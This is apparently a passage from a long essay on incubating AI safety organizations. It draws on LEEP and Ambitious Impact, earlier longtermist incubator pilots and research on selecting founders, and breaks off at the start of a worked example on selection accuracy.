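By the end of its first year, LEEP was working in three countries and had one government's commitment to regulate. It took three years to get evidence about the paint itself. In September 2023, LEEP and the Malawi Bureau of Standards bought 20 cans of paint in the city of Blantyre and had a laboratory test them. LEEP's *Malawi follow-up study results* estimates that the market share of brands selling lead paint had fallen from 67% in 2021 to 24%, a drop of 64%, compared with LEEP's forecast of 53%.

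Most of the drop came from one brand, Rainbow, which had about 45% of the market. The market shares were rough estimates from conversations with manufacturers and shops. The study also had no comparison country to show what would have happened without LEEP, although Rainbow publicly credited LEEP with helping it switch.

Paint in Malawi contains much less lead than it did in 2021, but the share of the market over the legal limit has recently risen. LEEP's *2025 in Review* (2026) reports that brands using lead ingredients have 4% of the market, down from 89% in 2021 (a different baseline from the earlier study's 67%). Brands with 48% of the market exceed the legal limit, up from 35% in 2024, because two large manufacturers have a contamination problem. Their paint is 10 to 100 parts per million over the limit, whereas paint in 2021 was thousands over.

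LEEP now has 43 staff and programs in 40 countries, and seven governments have adopted regulations with its help. In 2024 LEEP estimated an average cost of $4.49 per DALY-equivalent across 13 countries, with a 90% interval of $0.78 to $12.93. It calls the model behind this estimate "mostly predictive", and the model leaves out what donors would otherwise have funded. The World Bank's *Massive Returns* also suggests that the work is very good value, putting the benefit of ending lead paint in Malawi at $101 to $705 per dollar spent. In 2020, AIM had expected lead paint regulation to return $74 per dollar.

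AIM's first cost estimate was about 35 times LEEP's latest one, partly because the models and countries differ. The estimate was still good enough to identify a promising idea. But a strict cutoff, such as the bar of about $100 per DALY that Charity Entrepreneurship used in a later round, might have excluded that idea.

### Whether the model transfers to AI safety

LEEP had four advantages. AIM could estimate its costs and benefits before it existed, and its founders soon learned whether the work was succeeding. They needed little specialist knowledge at the start, and failure would mostly have wasted money and time. An AI safety program can easily copy AIM's timetable, but these advantages are harder to reproduce and vary with the kind of organization.

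| Condition | Research | Policy | Field-building | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits are predictable | No | Costs only | Partly, per person trained or placed | Partly, if customers will pay |
| Feedback within two years | On experiments, rarely on risk | On laws passed, rarely on risk | On jobs and skills | On sales and use |
| Founders need little specialist knowledge | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
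| Failure does little harm | Usually, unless the work speeds up AI | Not reliably | Usually | Not reliably |

AIM itself has found it difficult to predict costs and benefits outside global health. AIM wrote in 2026 that animal welfare has far fewer well-evidenced interventions that nobody is already pursuing. For the round that starts in February 2027, its researchers are therefore assessing more than 100 "frontier problems" and will mostly leave the solutions to the founders. After the nine-week program, founders will have three paid months to talk to people in the industry and test approaches before they ask for seed funding.

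The history of the Shrimp Welfare Project supports this change. In 2020, AIM's researchers modeled a charity that would subsidize aeration for shrimp farmers in Vietnam, but they urged its founders to stay flexible. The charity now provides producers in nine countries with electrical stunners, which reduce suffering at slaughter. AIM had chosen a good problem, but the founders found a different solution. AI safety is closer to animal welfare than to global health in this respect, so the newer format is probably the better one to copy.

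LEEP could measure the lead in a can of paint and rely on established medical research about what lead does to children, but nobody can measure how much a safety paper or an AI law has reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Commenting on Catalyze's plans, Collman described feedback on the most important kinds of progress as "sparse-to-non-existent". An incubator therefore has to use proxies, and the obvious ones are those everyone else already uses, which steers founders toward crowded areas. Collman expected such a program to favor organizations that move efficiently over those that have chosen a good direction.

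Field-building and product organizations get feedback sooner, but on easier questions. A training program can find out within a year whether its participants got safety jobs, and a company knows whether people are buying its product. Neither result shows whether the jobs or the product make AI safer.

**Specialist knowledge.** Founders of AI safety organizations may need more expertise than the founders of AIM's charities did. Coulter was a hospital doctor before joining the program, according to the careers organization 80,000 Hours, and one of the Shrimp Welfare Project's founders came from private equity. They could bring in experts for the technical parts, as LEEP did with a paint technologist. LEEP could also use a model law that the United Nations had already written. The founder of an AI policy organization may have to help work out what the law should say, and the founder of a research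 organization has to judge which research is worth doing. BlueDot Impact therefore asks applicants to its AI safety incubator for knowledge of both AI safety and a relevant field. Some field-building work requires less expertise, because a good organizer can ask researchers to choose the curriculum or the mentors.

**Harm from failure.** AIM's researchers look for possible harm. For example, they worried that farmers with better aeration might crowd more shrimp into each pond, so they suggested subsidizing only farmers who stay under a maximum density. The possible harm from an AI organization is much larger. Another commenter on Catalyze's call said that all the leading AI companies seemed to have begun as attempts to found safety organizations. Someone else disagreed, because Anthropic planned from the start to build large models, but accepted that safety was part of the motivation. Catalyze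 answered that it would select participants for their values and help them choose legal structures that make it harder to abandon the original mission.

AIM's original procedure suits field-building best and research worst. Policy and product organizations can use parts of it if the program checks more carefully for harm.

### AIM's own position on AI safety

AIM has not announced an incubation round for AI safety. Up to 2024 it worked mostly on global health, animal welfare, biosecurity and projects that support effective altruism itself, according to a profile on the EA Forum. Its 2026 rounds covered animals, health, climate and philanthropy. For 2027 it plans an animal round, then one on health systems, livelihoods and economic growth. The philanthropy round is the closest of these to AI safety field-building. In *Want to start a Philanthropic Organization?*, Ambitious Impact (2025) planned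 to launch three to five organizations that would improve how donors give.

AIM also incubated companies through its Founding to Give program, which launched 24 startups over two cohorts. The founders pledged to give effective charities half of what they would make from selling their companies. AIM stopped running the program in June 2026 to focus on nonprofits. Direct costs were about £260,000 per cohort, or roughly £22,000 per startup, but an independent program would probably cost more because this one used AIM's existing staff and systems.

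In *AIM's Founding to Give Program*, Baas, T.K. and Ambitious Impact (2026) partly agreed with a reader who said the program had probably changed little, since people who want to build companies and give money away would do so anyway. Before the program, the median founder estimated a 65–75% chance of founding something within three years without it. But founders said they would otherwise have donated only about 10% of the proceeds, so the program seems to have affected their giving more than their decision to found. Both figures are the founders' own guesses.

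Baas and colleagues concluded that incubators for a single industry would work better than broad ones, because participants would find co-founders more easily and the program would know more of the right customers and investors. They were thinking of fields such as health and biotech, but the same reasoning supports dedicated AI safety programs. They also think founding a company in order to donate the proceeds is promising only for people building "on the frontiers of AI", which is a concern for AI safety because it could mean funding good causes by making AI more capable.

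AIM has also conceded that its charity program's norms on stipends and salaries kept out people with higher financial needs, so participants can now request up to $10,000 a month. It also suspects that ready-made ideas put off many strong founders, who see finding the solution as the best part of the job. The 2027 animal round is meant to attract these founders and to test AIM's hypothesis that a program built around one field produces more field leaders.

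## Starting from an idea or from a founder

Most programs start from either an idea or a founder. A founder-first program can gather capable people who have nothing good to build, while an idea-first program can research a plan thoroughly and then find nobody suited to carry it out. Two early programs wrote frankly about these problems. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project tried both approaches in 2020 and 2021, and Rethink Priorities' Existential Security Team took the idea-first approach to AI risk in 2023. In its 2027 animal round, AIM will instead pick the problems and leave the solutions to the founders.

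### The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project

Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran the project from April 2020 to May 2021. (Ben Clifford is not the Clifford who co-founded Entrepreneur First.) They wanted more people to start organizations that would benefit the long-term future by working on AI, biological threats or the longtermist community itself. Open Philanthropy granted $680,000 in two installments, and the Long-Term Future Fund set aside another $200,000 for founders, most of which went unused. The project used about $300,000 and two person-years.

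In June 2020 the team surveyed potential founders. More than 250 replied, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both longtermist work and entrepreneurship, even though longtermist experience meant only roughly one or two years in a relevant field. After 40 long interviews the next year, the team estimated that one to three dozen people had both backgrounds. It may have missed some because it had promoted the survey only moderately.

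Survey respondents said a lack of money or time held them back. Most interviewees said money wasn't the problem, and the team concluded that they mainly lacked a structure to work in and good advisers.

In the fall of 2020 the team ran a founder-first fellowship. Ten people spent about 16 hours a week for ten weeks looking for and testing ideas, without having to commit to one beforehand. They had weekly coaching, group meetings and introductions to advisers. The fellowship cost about $80,000, of which $50,000 was staff time and $30,000 was stipends. Staff and advisers put in roughly 1,300 hours, or 130 for each fellow.

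One fellow dropped out. The other nine formed two pairs and five solo projects, so seven groups could pitch to a panel of four grantmakers for up to $100,000. Five applied, and the panel made three offers:

- $53,000 to Josh Jacobson for six months of research on practical ways to improve productivity and protect lives, such as cleaner air and preparation for nuclear war.
- $30,000 to a team that wanted to spend three months exploring how to grow effective altruism, partly through books.
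- $16,000 to one person for a career change.

Only Jacobson took the money. The other two offers were small because the panel didn't know what either recipient would end up doing, not because it lacked money. It had more than $300,000 available and had offered the field-building team more than it requested. More generally, funders did not trust the fellows to make their ideas work alone, and preferred short grants with frequent check-ins. The team later admitted that it had been too enthusiastic about the fellows to challenge them fully on the limits of their expertise. The fellows liked the program, but that was a poor guide to whether it would produce organizations, since its one success was a research grant to an individual.

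In spring 2021 the team started from ideas instead. It picked 15 from existing lists, most of them described in one sentence to a few paragraphs. For each idea it first found a "patron", a respected member of the community who could advise the founder, and then looked for a founder. Of the 50 people it contacted, 90% replied, 22% were willing to advise and 24% applied to be the founder. The team found at least some promising candidates for every idea, including those that required specialist experience.

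Yet only one of the 15 ideas reached the stage where its patron evaluated candidates. About 80% of the potential patrons were interested, but 44% decided that the timing was wrong and 22% lost enthusiasm while discussing their idea in detail. Some ideas turned out to need a research project first, or to be several years too early. Most patrons also wanted the founder to have continuing support, which the team couldn't promise because it didn't know how long it would exist.

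People were therefore quite willing to take on someone else's idea. The ideas were the weaker part. The experts the team consulted could not name any that were obviously good and ready to start, and most thought the best idea depended on who was available to pursue it. Neither pilot included the months of work needed to turn a one-line idea into a plan that a funder would trust a particular person to carry out.

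The project closed mainly because its staff left. One founder took another job in the fall of 2020, one decided to go to graduate school, and the third didn't want to continue alone. One of them also doubted the program's value, and the team acknowledged that some might have stayed if the work had looked more promising. The closure is weak evidence against either approach, since neither pilot had a second round.

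The team came to favor what it called a foundry, an organization whose staff know a single field and develop and launch ideas in it. It warned against relying on outside experts to approve ideas, because only the program's own staff would know both the idea and the applicant. It was also unenthusiastic about helping existing organizations. Leung had advised three in the summer of 2020 and concluded that they could probably have found reasonable help elsewhere.

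### The dispute over a "Y Combinator for longtermism"

The team disagreed with frequent suggestions that longtermism needed its own Y Combinator, which would back many young teams and let them improve their ideas by trial and error. It estimated that there were only hundreds of potential longtermist founders, compared with tens of thousands in technology, and fewer than 20 existing longtermist startups to choose among. Technology founders can find a good idea by seeing what customers will buy, whereas longtermist founders need research and forecasting. The team also worried that a failed project might do harm.

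A forum user called An1lam, writing partly on behalf of another user, worried that this would discourage people who ought to try. An1lam argued that nobody would need a program to create experienced longtermist founders if there were already plenty of them. As far as An1lam knew, Nick Bostrom had never founded an institute before the Future of Humanity Institute, and the founders of GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism were also first-time founders. Y Combinator started when there were fewer startup founders, and such a program could enlarge the pool. An1lam also noted that effective altruists already got a lot of practice in the skills the team valued most, such as strategic thinking and introspection. A program could instead push them to build something and show it to users early.

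Leung agreed with much of this, saying that the project had set out to fix the shortage of experience and that the team had meant only that few people were ready to start a substantial organization immediately. Leung wanted founders to show that they had thought about possible harm, and expected most funders to support a risky project if its expected value was still high. On Y Combinator, Leung put little weight on the small number of founders and relied mainly on the difficulty of finding good ideas.

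Other commenters supported Leung on that point. One complained that people asked for longtermist startup ideas tend to propose yet another donation app or fundraising organization. Another contrasted the field with Dropbox, whose founders could become leading experts on storing files online just by building the product, because no experts existed yet. The commenter argued that nobody can become an expert on AI or biological risks that way, and that a failed attempt can do more damage. An1lam ended up thinking that they agreed more than they disagreed, but still differed somewhat over how much caution the risk of harm justified.

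An1lam seems right that a program shouldn't require founders to have founded something before. But Bostrom was already an established researcher on the questions the institute would study, so his example is weak evidence that founders don't need expertise. A program that wants to take chances on junior people could relax the requirement for founding experience and still require expertise.

The team's view that there were almost no ideas for conventional startup founders was reasonable in 2021 but is out of date for AI. Companies now pay for AI security, and investors have backed startups such as those in Seldon's first batch. A program like Y Combinator is a sensible way to create such companies, although it will have to discard many profitable ideas. One entrepreneur in the discussion reported sometimes testing about nine potentially lucrative ideas before finding one that might also do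 a lot of good.

### The Existential Security Team's funnel

In February 2023, Rethink Priorities invited expressions of interest from people who might lead a longtermist incubator. Its Existential Security Team began incubating projects in April with four full-time staff, who had worked on existential risk for one to five years. Some had already co-founded organizations. The team started with all existential risks but narrowed its focus to AI after a couple of months, because growing public concern seemed to have made progress there easier.

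Rethink Priorities gathered about 300 ideas and seriously considered 19 of them. It compared ideas by their potential impact, cost, risk of harm, neglectedness and how easily someone could pilot them. It then searched for founders for four ideas and found a founding team for one. By December the work had taken about 2.5 staff-years. The team had spent another 0.4 staff-years directly running an AI advocacy project that came out of the same research.

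The idea that got founders was a program to help university students worried about AI risk start careers in US policy. Rethink Priorities (2023) advertised for one full-time founder or two part-time ones and gave applicants four weeks to apply. It offered a full-time stipend of $4,500 to $6,500 a month during the pilot, seed funding, introductions to funders, and help with research and operations. An advisory committee would oversee the project at first. If the pilot went well, the founders could turn the project into an independent organization and set their own salaries.

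The advertisement required motivation to reduce extreme risks from AI, but listed familiarity with US policy and experience running university programs only as desirable. Few candidates had such skills. Snodin thought the lack of long-term financial security might have put off the most experienced people.

Rethink Priorities chose Coby Joseph, who had founded a university nonprofit that raised $300,000 for charity over three years, and Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer who had worked at a legal software startup. According to Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*, they had never worked together, and a falling-out was among the risks the project planned for. They were to spend four to six months from January 2024 designing and running a pilot. Renan Araujo, who had been on the Existential Security Team, awarded them $25,000 for venues and other expenses. Rethink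 Priorities guaranteed up to $50,000 so they could start before other funders decided.

Araujo disclosed that the idea came from his former team and that he would help oversee the project. He thought it was worth funding partly for what people could learn from it, because he knew of no other case in the field where someone had used a formal hiring process to find and pair founders.

It is unclear what became of the pilot, but it may have grown into the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which trains law students, policy researchers and government staff. Vista started in about 2024, and Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* lists it among the projects the organization supported that year. The timing and subject fit, but they don't prove a connection.

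If Vista did come from the pilot, the team's only outside launch has done well. Open Philanthropy's *The Vista Institute for AI Policy* records a grant of $846,265. By spring 2026 Vista had trained more than 75 people and was recruiting its fifth employee, according to Torre's job advertisement, *Head of Operations at Vista Institute for AI Policy*. That April it led a two-day exercise on AI and national security for law students and faculty (Drexel Kline School of Law, *AI Policy Simulation with the Vista Institute for AI Policy*, 2026).

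Snodin made a very rough estimate, based on the team's results, that five full-time staff with similar skills would launch about two projects a year. The estimate doubles the team's output of one launch from 2.5 staff-years of work. A second year might have gone faster because the staff would already have had a process and a stock of researched ideas, but the next search might also have found nobody.

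### Why the team moved away from incubation

The team had planned to launch one project by the end of October 2023 and was going to be about two months late. Snodin did not consider this pace a strong reason to stop, but gave three other reasons for stopping.

Funders had a higher bar, took longer to decide, and were more skeptical of incubation than the team expected. The shortage of money also weakened the case for adding organizations. The team found it hard to raise money for its own work too.

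Most of the AI ideas involved no product and offered little quick feedback. Founders needed to know the field, have contacts in it, and care about the risks enough to avoid making them worse. The team had hoped to recruit experienced entrepreneurs who were new to effective altruism, but such people were a poor fit for this work. Many of the ideas also needed an existing organization willing to take them on more than they needed a new one.

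*Founders.* The team found fewer strong candidates than it had expected. Snodin was especially unsure about this point, having run only one full search.

The funding problem was partly temporary, and Snodin expected conditions to improve within one or two years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reports that philanthropies and government officials now ask it for more ideas to fund. IFP has therefore turned its Launch Sequence, a collection of proposals, into an ongoing idea-first program. It looks for ideas, has experts vet them, writes project plans, and then matches funders with founders. The program supplies the detailed plans that the 15 ideas in the 2021 matchmaking pilot lacked, but it does not by itself produce founders with the right expertise.

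The team also came to doubt its research method. It had scored ideas against weighted criteria, and Snodin later thought it would have been better to learn in depth how leading people in the field saw the problem. Another option was to build knowledge and contacts in one area, such as US AI policy, before considering specific projects. At least once, the team investigated an apparent gap fairly thoroughly and only later discovered how many people were already working on it. Meanwhile, several promising founders who were already well connected in the field asked for help unprompted, and the team had little to offer them.

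### Starting the project inside an existing organization

When the team stopped looking for outside founders by default, it considered running projects in-house, among other alternatives. One commenter on Snodin's account thought that large think tanks could often start a project more effectively than a small incubator, because they already have money, contacts and a reputation.

Rethink Priorities had done this before. Araujo began Condor Camp as a research project there. The program looks for talented people in Brazil to work on existential risks. According to Rethink Priorities, he ran a pilot and about a year of experiments before Carmen Medina replaced him as director. Medina could therefore judge the program by its results, while Joseph and Saxena had only a proposal.

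The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organization, did something similar for a technical problem. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes how it incubated the SL5 Task Force, which works on protecting AI companies' secrets, including model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). A group unknown to the companies and the government would have found it much harder to get them to listen.

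However, the leader of an in-house project remains an employee who can move to other work if the project struggles, and the parent organization may continue it out of habit. The parent should agree in advance on what the pilot has to achieve and who will lead the project if it succeeds.

Rethink Priorities now mostly helps people who bring their own project. By the end of 2025, it had received 195 expressions of interest in its fiscal sponsorship and supported 15 projects, according to its *Special Projects*. With this approach, it doesn't have to search for founders, but it can't support a needed project that nobody has offered to start.

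### Why easier founding favors easy ideas

Joe Collman's comment on Catalyze Impact's plans raises a problem for both approaches. Collman expected the most valuable organizations to be among the hardest to create. If a program makes every organization a little easier to create, people will still start the easiest ones first. Those are often based on ideas that others are already pursuing, because funders understand them and plenty of people have the right skills.

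Giving every founder equal help can even strengthen the incentive to choose an easier idea. Suppose one founder needs six months to make an idea fundable, and another with a stranger idea needs 24. A program that saves each of them three months cuts the first founder's wait in half but the second's by only an eighth. Collman still thought that making every idea easier to pursue would be a modest improvement, but wanted programs to help most with the hardest ones.

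Idea-first programs have the same problem, because someone has to decide which ideas go forward. The Existential Security Team favored neglected ideas, which helps, but it also favored ideas that were easy to pilot, which gives an advantage to familiar kinds of work. The only project to get founders was a university program that could begin with a single event. That may well have been a good choice, but a team with a slow or unusual research plan would have struggled to get through the same selection process.

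Collman suggested several ways to counteract this:

- Spend a disproportionate share of the program's help on people whose ideas are hard to explain. If they cannot explain the idea yet, the program can help them explain how they intend to work on it.
- Judge ideas by several different measures, and take them from different people. One person's measures all tend to reflect the same assumptions. Collman even thought it a bad sign if everyone on the staff clearly understood why every measure mattered.
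- Ask funders to give the two years of security that exploration needs to the founders themselves, even if the organization gets only a short grant.
- Reward organizations for changing direction when they find something better. In Collman's view they seldom make a radical change later unless they were open to it from the start.
- Avoid setting a target for the number of launches. The people who quickly found a mediocre organization might have built an excellent one if they had taken longer.

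Catalyze replied that Collman had made some valid points and that it would take them into consideration, without committing to any of them.

The first two suggestions have a drawback that Collman didn't discuss. Many ideas are hard to explain because they are confused, and a program that gives credit for obscurity will attract more of them. One solution is to reserve one or two places in each cohort for unusual ideas and let separate judges, who know the subject well enough to tell a difficult idea from a muddled one, fill them. The program can fill the other places through its ordinary process, so a few bad guesses won't ruin the cohort.

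### Which start suits which project

The choice depends largely on whether the plan or the founder would be harder to replace. A program can write the plan first and then recruit if several capable people could carry it out, but it should find the founder first if the plan depends on one person's judgment.

| Project | Start from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research on a new agenda | Founder | The agenda depends on the judgment of the person leading it |
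| Research that extends existing work | Existing organization | The work needs mentors and colleagues more than it needs independence |
| Policy or advocacy | Idea, chosen by people who work in that policy area | Outsiders easily overlook existing efforts and possible harms |
| Training and other field-building | Idea | Staff can specify the work in advance, and a founder can test it within months |
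| Commercial product | Founder | Founders can learn from customers and change the product, but someone must check that it improves safety |
| Work that needs access to governments or AI companies | Existing organization | New founders would have to build up contacts and trust from nothing |
| Important problem with no known solution | Problem, with founders free to choose the solution | Staff can show that the problem matters before anyone knows what will work |

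The choice also depends on the program staff's knowledge and contacts. Staff who don't know a field well enough to come up with good ideas shouldn't choose ideas for others. They can run a founder-first program only if they have advisers who will challenge the founders' plans, which the 2020 fellowship did too little of. Staff who know a field well but have no access to strong founders should probably develop ideas with a partner who has that access.

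An idea-first program should approach possible founders and funders early, perhaps when it has narrowed its list to about ten ideas. A few conversations take little time, and the program may learn from them that the only suitable people are busy or that someone is already doing the work. It can then spend its research time on ideas that somebody might take up.

Sometimes a good idea attracts no suitable founder. The program can then offer the plan to an existing organization, publish it, or set it aside for a year. Appointing the best of a weak group of candidates is usually worse than any of these. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship team warned that a founder who does an ambitious project badly can put people off trying it again.

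## Finding, selecting and matching founders

Staff at Ambitious Impact (AIM) concluded from five years of incubating charities that the quality of the founding team was the best predictor of a charity's impact. AIM's *Talent identification as an underappreciated career option* gives this as a reason to hire a specialist in vetting applicants. But this is the staff's own judgment, and any team looks strong once its charity has succeeded. Selectors have to recognize strong founders beforehand, from a few hours of evidence about each, and research on business founders suggests they do this badly.

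### Where to look

An open call costs little and reaches people the staff don't know, but many suitable people rule themselves out. Charity Entrepreneurship says more than half of its most successful founders didn't think they should apply. *How I got accepted into AIM's Charity Entrepreneurship* is the account of one founder who applied after the deadline, as a college student with no experience in global health. That founder now runs a charity that keeps contraceptives in stock at Nigerian health facilities. Charity Entrepreneurship doesn't say how many of its unsuccessful founders had the same doubts, so its figure supports encouraging hesitant people to apply but not favoring them in selection.

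Senior people with good jobs seldom look for incubators, so incubators have to approach them. Catalyze Impact's *Talent Lead* (2025) advertised for a recruiter to run outreach campaigns, headhunt and represent Catalyze at conferences. The recruiter would be Catalyze's second or third hire, at $75,000 to $150,000 a year. Headhunting reaches better-qualified people, but mostly people the recruiter's contacts already know.

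A program can also recruit from particular professions. AIM lists veterinarians, engineers, supply chain managers and recruiters among the backgrounds it wants for its animal round. Charity Entrepreneurship opened a separate specialist track for two ideas that needed unusual expertise, one on foreign aid and one on salt intake, and expected few applicants to fit. An AI safety incubator that wanted a hardware security company could open a similar track for chip engineers.

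### What to select for

Catalyze Impact published its criteria in its 2024 call. Every applicant needed commitment, grit, a wish to prevent severe harm from AI, and a "scout mindset", meaning a readiness to look for opposing evidence and change course. Applicants also had to bring a preliminary plan for a research organization or be willing to join someone who had one. Ideally, they would fit one of three profiles:

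- *Technical:* research or engineering experience and a good understanding of AI safety, for example from MATS.
- *Operational or entrepreneurial:* skills such as finance, law or hiring, or experience of founding something, plus the knowledge of AI safety that BlueDot's introductory course provides.
- *All-rounder:* some of both skill sets and at least a reasonable understanding of AI safety.

Entrepreneurs First (formerly Entrepreneur First) looks for ambition and "founder aptitude", which includes a habit of building something in response to problems. Samantha Kagel, AIM's chief executive, told Coefficient Giving that AIM looks for grit, "irrepressibility" and a dogged focus on impact (*How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026)).

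**Concern and drive.** In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that people who worry more about AI tend to have less entrepreneurial drive. Kidd thinks the people most alert to catastrophe are often skeptical, cautious and drawn to theory, while launching a company and charming investors takes a different temperament. Kidd offers no data for this, and the way a program selects participants could easily create the same pattern. If a program admits anyone who is outstanding in either quality, most participants will have only one, so the two will look opposed within the cohort even if they are unrelated among applicants.

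Catalyze's profiles avoid the problem by letting one founder supply most of the technical knowledge and the other most of the business skill. Both founders still need to be at least somewhat concerned about AI. Otherwise, whichever founder is better at raising money may set the company's direction.

**Seniority and availability.** Entrepreneurs First says its program is most valuable early in a career, and requires participants to move to one of its cities and work full time. Few people with families or senior jobs can do that. Even accepted candidates may decline. A friend of the student founder turned down a place at AIM because he lacked the flexibility that year, and then found a career that suited him better. Catalyze ran its first phase online, and BlueDot's program takes only five days and doesn't require anyone to quit a job. A program that wants experienced founders probably has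 to change its terms as well as its advertising.

**Sincerity and skill at pleasing selectors.** After its 2019 round, Charity Entrepreneurship advised future applicants to "develop and showcase" their dedication to doing the most good and their understanding of effective altruism. Of those it accepted, 88% had rated their familiarity with effective altruism as high or very high, compared with 46% of all applicants. It accepted nobody who rated theirs as low or none. Familiarity may be a real advantage, but applicants can claim it without proof or acquire it from a reading list.

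Habryka worries that applicants will game selection, so he prefers evidence that takes longer to fake. He wants founders to have shown in public writing that they understand the strategic problem, or to have spent a substantial period with a mentor who has. Kidd agrees that founders should circulate their plans for criticism, but doesn't think they all need to publish research or write on forums. Kidd seems right about operations staff, who may have excellent judgment but no publications. Selectors could ask them what they have already done about AI risk that took their own time or money. Selectors also need further checks to screen out people who might do harm.

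### Whether a research organization needs an experienced founder

Neel Nanda thinks successful safety organizations nearly always have a highly experienced co-founder, and most of the research organizations on Kidd's list of successes fit this view. Before starting Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest safety organizations. Beth Barnes of METR had worked on safety at OpenAI, and Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce was a Berkeley professor who had published on safety for years. Apollo comes closest to an exception. MIRI is a special case because the field barely existed when Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000.

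An incubator can deliberately try to pair experienced founders with technical researchers. Goodfire is the most useful example of such a pair. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, had previously built a recruiting company, and his co-founder Tom McGrath had worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind.

However, Kidd's list contains only successes. Experienced researchers may have led most of the failures too, in which case experience would be common among founders without making much difference. The list supports requiring one experienced founder on a research team by default, while allowing exceptions. Kidd, who had helped run a student effective altruism group before MATS, thinks the bar for field-building might be "surprisingly low".

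### The stages of selection

Each stage should take little time relative to how much the program learns from it. In 2019, applicants to Charity Entrepreneurship spent about 585 hours on the process, nearly three times as long as the staff did. Interviews took 56% of the staff's time. Test tasks took 56% of the applicants' time but at most 16% of the staff's, so a program that relies on them shifts much of the work of selection onto people it will reject.

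A short application form encourages busy people to apply. Charity Entrepreneurship's form took about an hour in 2019 and included three essay questions, while the current one takes 15 to 30 minutes. Essays have also become less informative. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied Freelancer.com after the site gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Letters became better tailored to the job, but the correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) also found that language models had weakened a signal of ability that employers used to rely on.

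Forms should therefore ask for checkable facts, such as what the applicant built, with whom, and what happened to it. Separate questions work better than a personal statement because a selector can see a blank under "organizations started", which a fluent paragraph can hide. *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026), which tests predictions of founders' success, notes that information is lost when software turns career records into prose, because empty fields drop out.

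Charity Entrepreneurship hides applicants' identities from reviewers where possible, to reduce bias. This is easy for test tasks but harder for work histories, which may reveal who the applicant is.

A work test shows how someone thinks about a founder's problems, and gives people without an impressive résumé a chance. But a language model can now do much of a three-hour take-home task, just as it can write much of an essay. Forbidding AI is hard to enforce and makes the test less like the job. It is probably better to allow it, then use 20 minutes of the interview to change one of the task's assumptions and have the applicant rework the answer.

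**Interviews.** Recorded interviews need no scheduling and give every applicant the same questions, but only a live interviewer can follow up on a vague answer. AIM uses one of each. In 2019 it held two live interviews. The second took 68 staff hours and probably repeated much of the first, since their scores had a correlation of 0.62. Interview scores also correlated more strongly with acceptance than test scores did (0.59 against 0.47), but staff used both to decide whom to accept, so these correlations don't show which better predicts success.

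**References.** A former colleague has seen the applicant work for months, including on bad days. Applicants choose friendly referees, so it helps to ask for someone they managed or someone who disagreed with them about a project. In a small field, references favor insiders because selectors already know whose praise to trust. A program can correct for this by calling outsiders' referees instead of relying on letters.

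In 2019, Charity Entrepreneurship converted applicants' answers into numbers wherever it could, to limit subjective bias. By 2024, AIM was looking for vetters who could weigh contradictory evidence, reach a sensible overall judgment and compare it with other evaluators' impressions. The two methods work well together if assessors score each applicant separately and then discuss only the applicants they disagree about.

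Programs must also decide whether to judge applicants' ideas. Manifund's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* shows that Catalyze planned to vet both applicants and their research directions, while Entrepreneurs First judges only people. Constellation sends anyone still exploring ideas to its Astra Fellowship, which is more useful than a plain rejection because a senior mentor there helps them define a project.

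### Whether selectors can predict success

One of the largest studies, McKenzie and Sansone's *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, followed entrants to YouWiN!, a Nigerian business plan competition that received 23,844 applications in 2011. A first screening reduced these to 6,000, and 4,517 applicants then submitted detailed plans. Twenty trained judges who knew the local business environment scored the plans without seeing names, usually taking 30 to 45 minutes for each. About 1,200 entrants won grants averaging almost $50,000, including 720 whom the organizers chose at random from the semifinalists. Three years later, the researchers had data on 2,128 of the businesses.

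Among entrants who didn't win, the judges' scores failed to predict survival, employment, sales or profits. Among winners, they predicted only employment, and that link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the size of the grant. The researchers also tried other ways of predicting which non-winners would be running a business after three years:

| Method | Correct predictions |
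|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 58.8% |
| Judges' scores | No better |
| Machine learning, with 566 possible predictors | 60.2–66.2% |
| Short lists of traits chosen by economists | 63.9–67.1% |
| Raven test alone | 67.1% |

The Raven test, here a set of 12 abstract pattern puzzles, did as well as anything else but was still wrong a third of the time. Measured ability didn't significantly predict results among the winners, so a grant may make up for some of the differences the test detects. That matters for incubators like AIM, which get seed funding for nearly every project. A standard grit questionnaire had no predictive power in the researchers' regressions, although both Catalyze and AIM look for grit. Even the best models typically identified only about 20% of the businesses that ended up in the top tenth.

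These results don't show that all selection is useless. The judges scored only people who had passed the first screening, which may have removed many weak applicants. Their score for "ability to manage", one of ten component scores, predicted all four outcomes among non-winners, though not among winners. McKenzie and Sansone also describe a competition in Ghana where judges' scores had some predictive power. Those businesses had been running for nine years on average, so the judges had track records to consider.

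Language models may pick founders somewhat better than people do. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky et al., 2025) gave nine models anonymized profiles of startup founders and asked which would succeed. Most beat the human benchmarks, and DeepSeek-V3's picks succeeded more than six times as often as the baseline. *VCBench* puts the market's success rate at 1.9%, so a sixfold improvement on that rate would mean that about 11% of picks succeeded. These models are now well out of date, and newer ones may do better.

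All these studies measure commercial success. No safety incubator appears to have published a comparison of its selection scores with what its founders later achieved, though any program that keeps its scores could make one.

### A worked example

Suppose 200 people apply for 20 places, and 20 of them (10%) could found a good organization. That is roughly the share of well-qualified people in the 2020 survey of would-be founders. "Accuracy" needs a definition here, since a test that rejected everyone would be right 90% of the time. Let an 80% accurate test be one that passes 80% of good founders and rejects 80% of the rest:

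Good founders who pass: 20 × 0.8 = 16

Others who pass: 180 × 0.2 = 36

So 52 people pass, of whom 16 (31%) are good founders. If the program fills its 20 places from these 52 at random, it will admit about 6 good founders and miss 14. The test rejects only 4 of those 14, and the other 10 pass but don't get a place.

| Selection method | People who pass | Good founders admitted | Good founders missed |
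|---|---|---|---|
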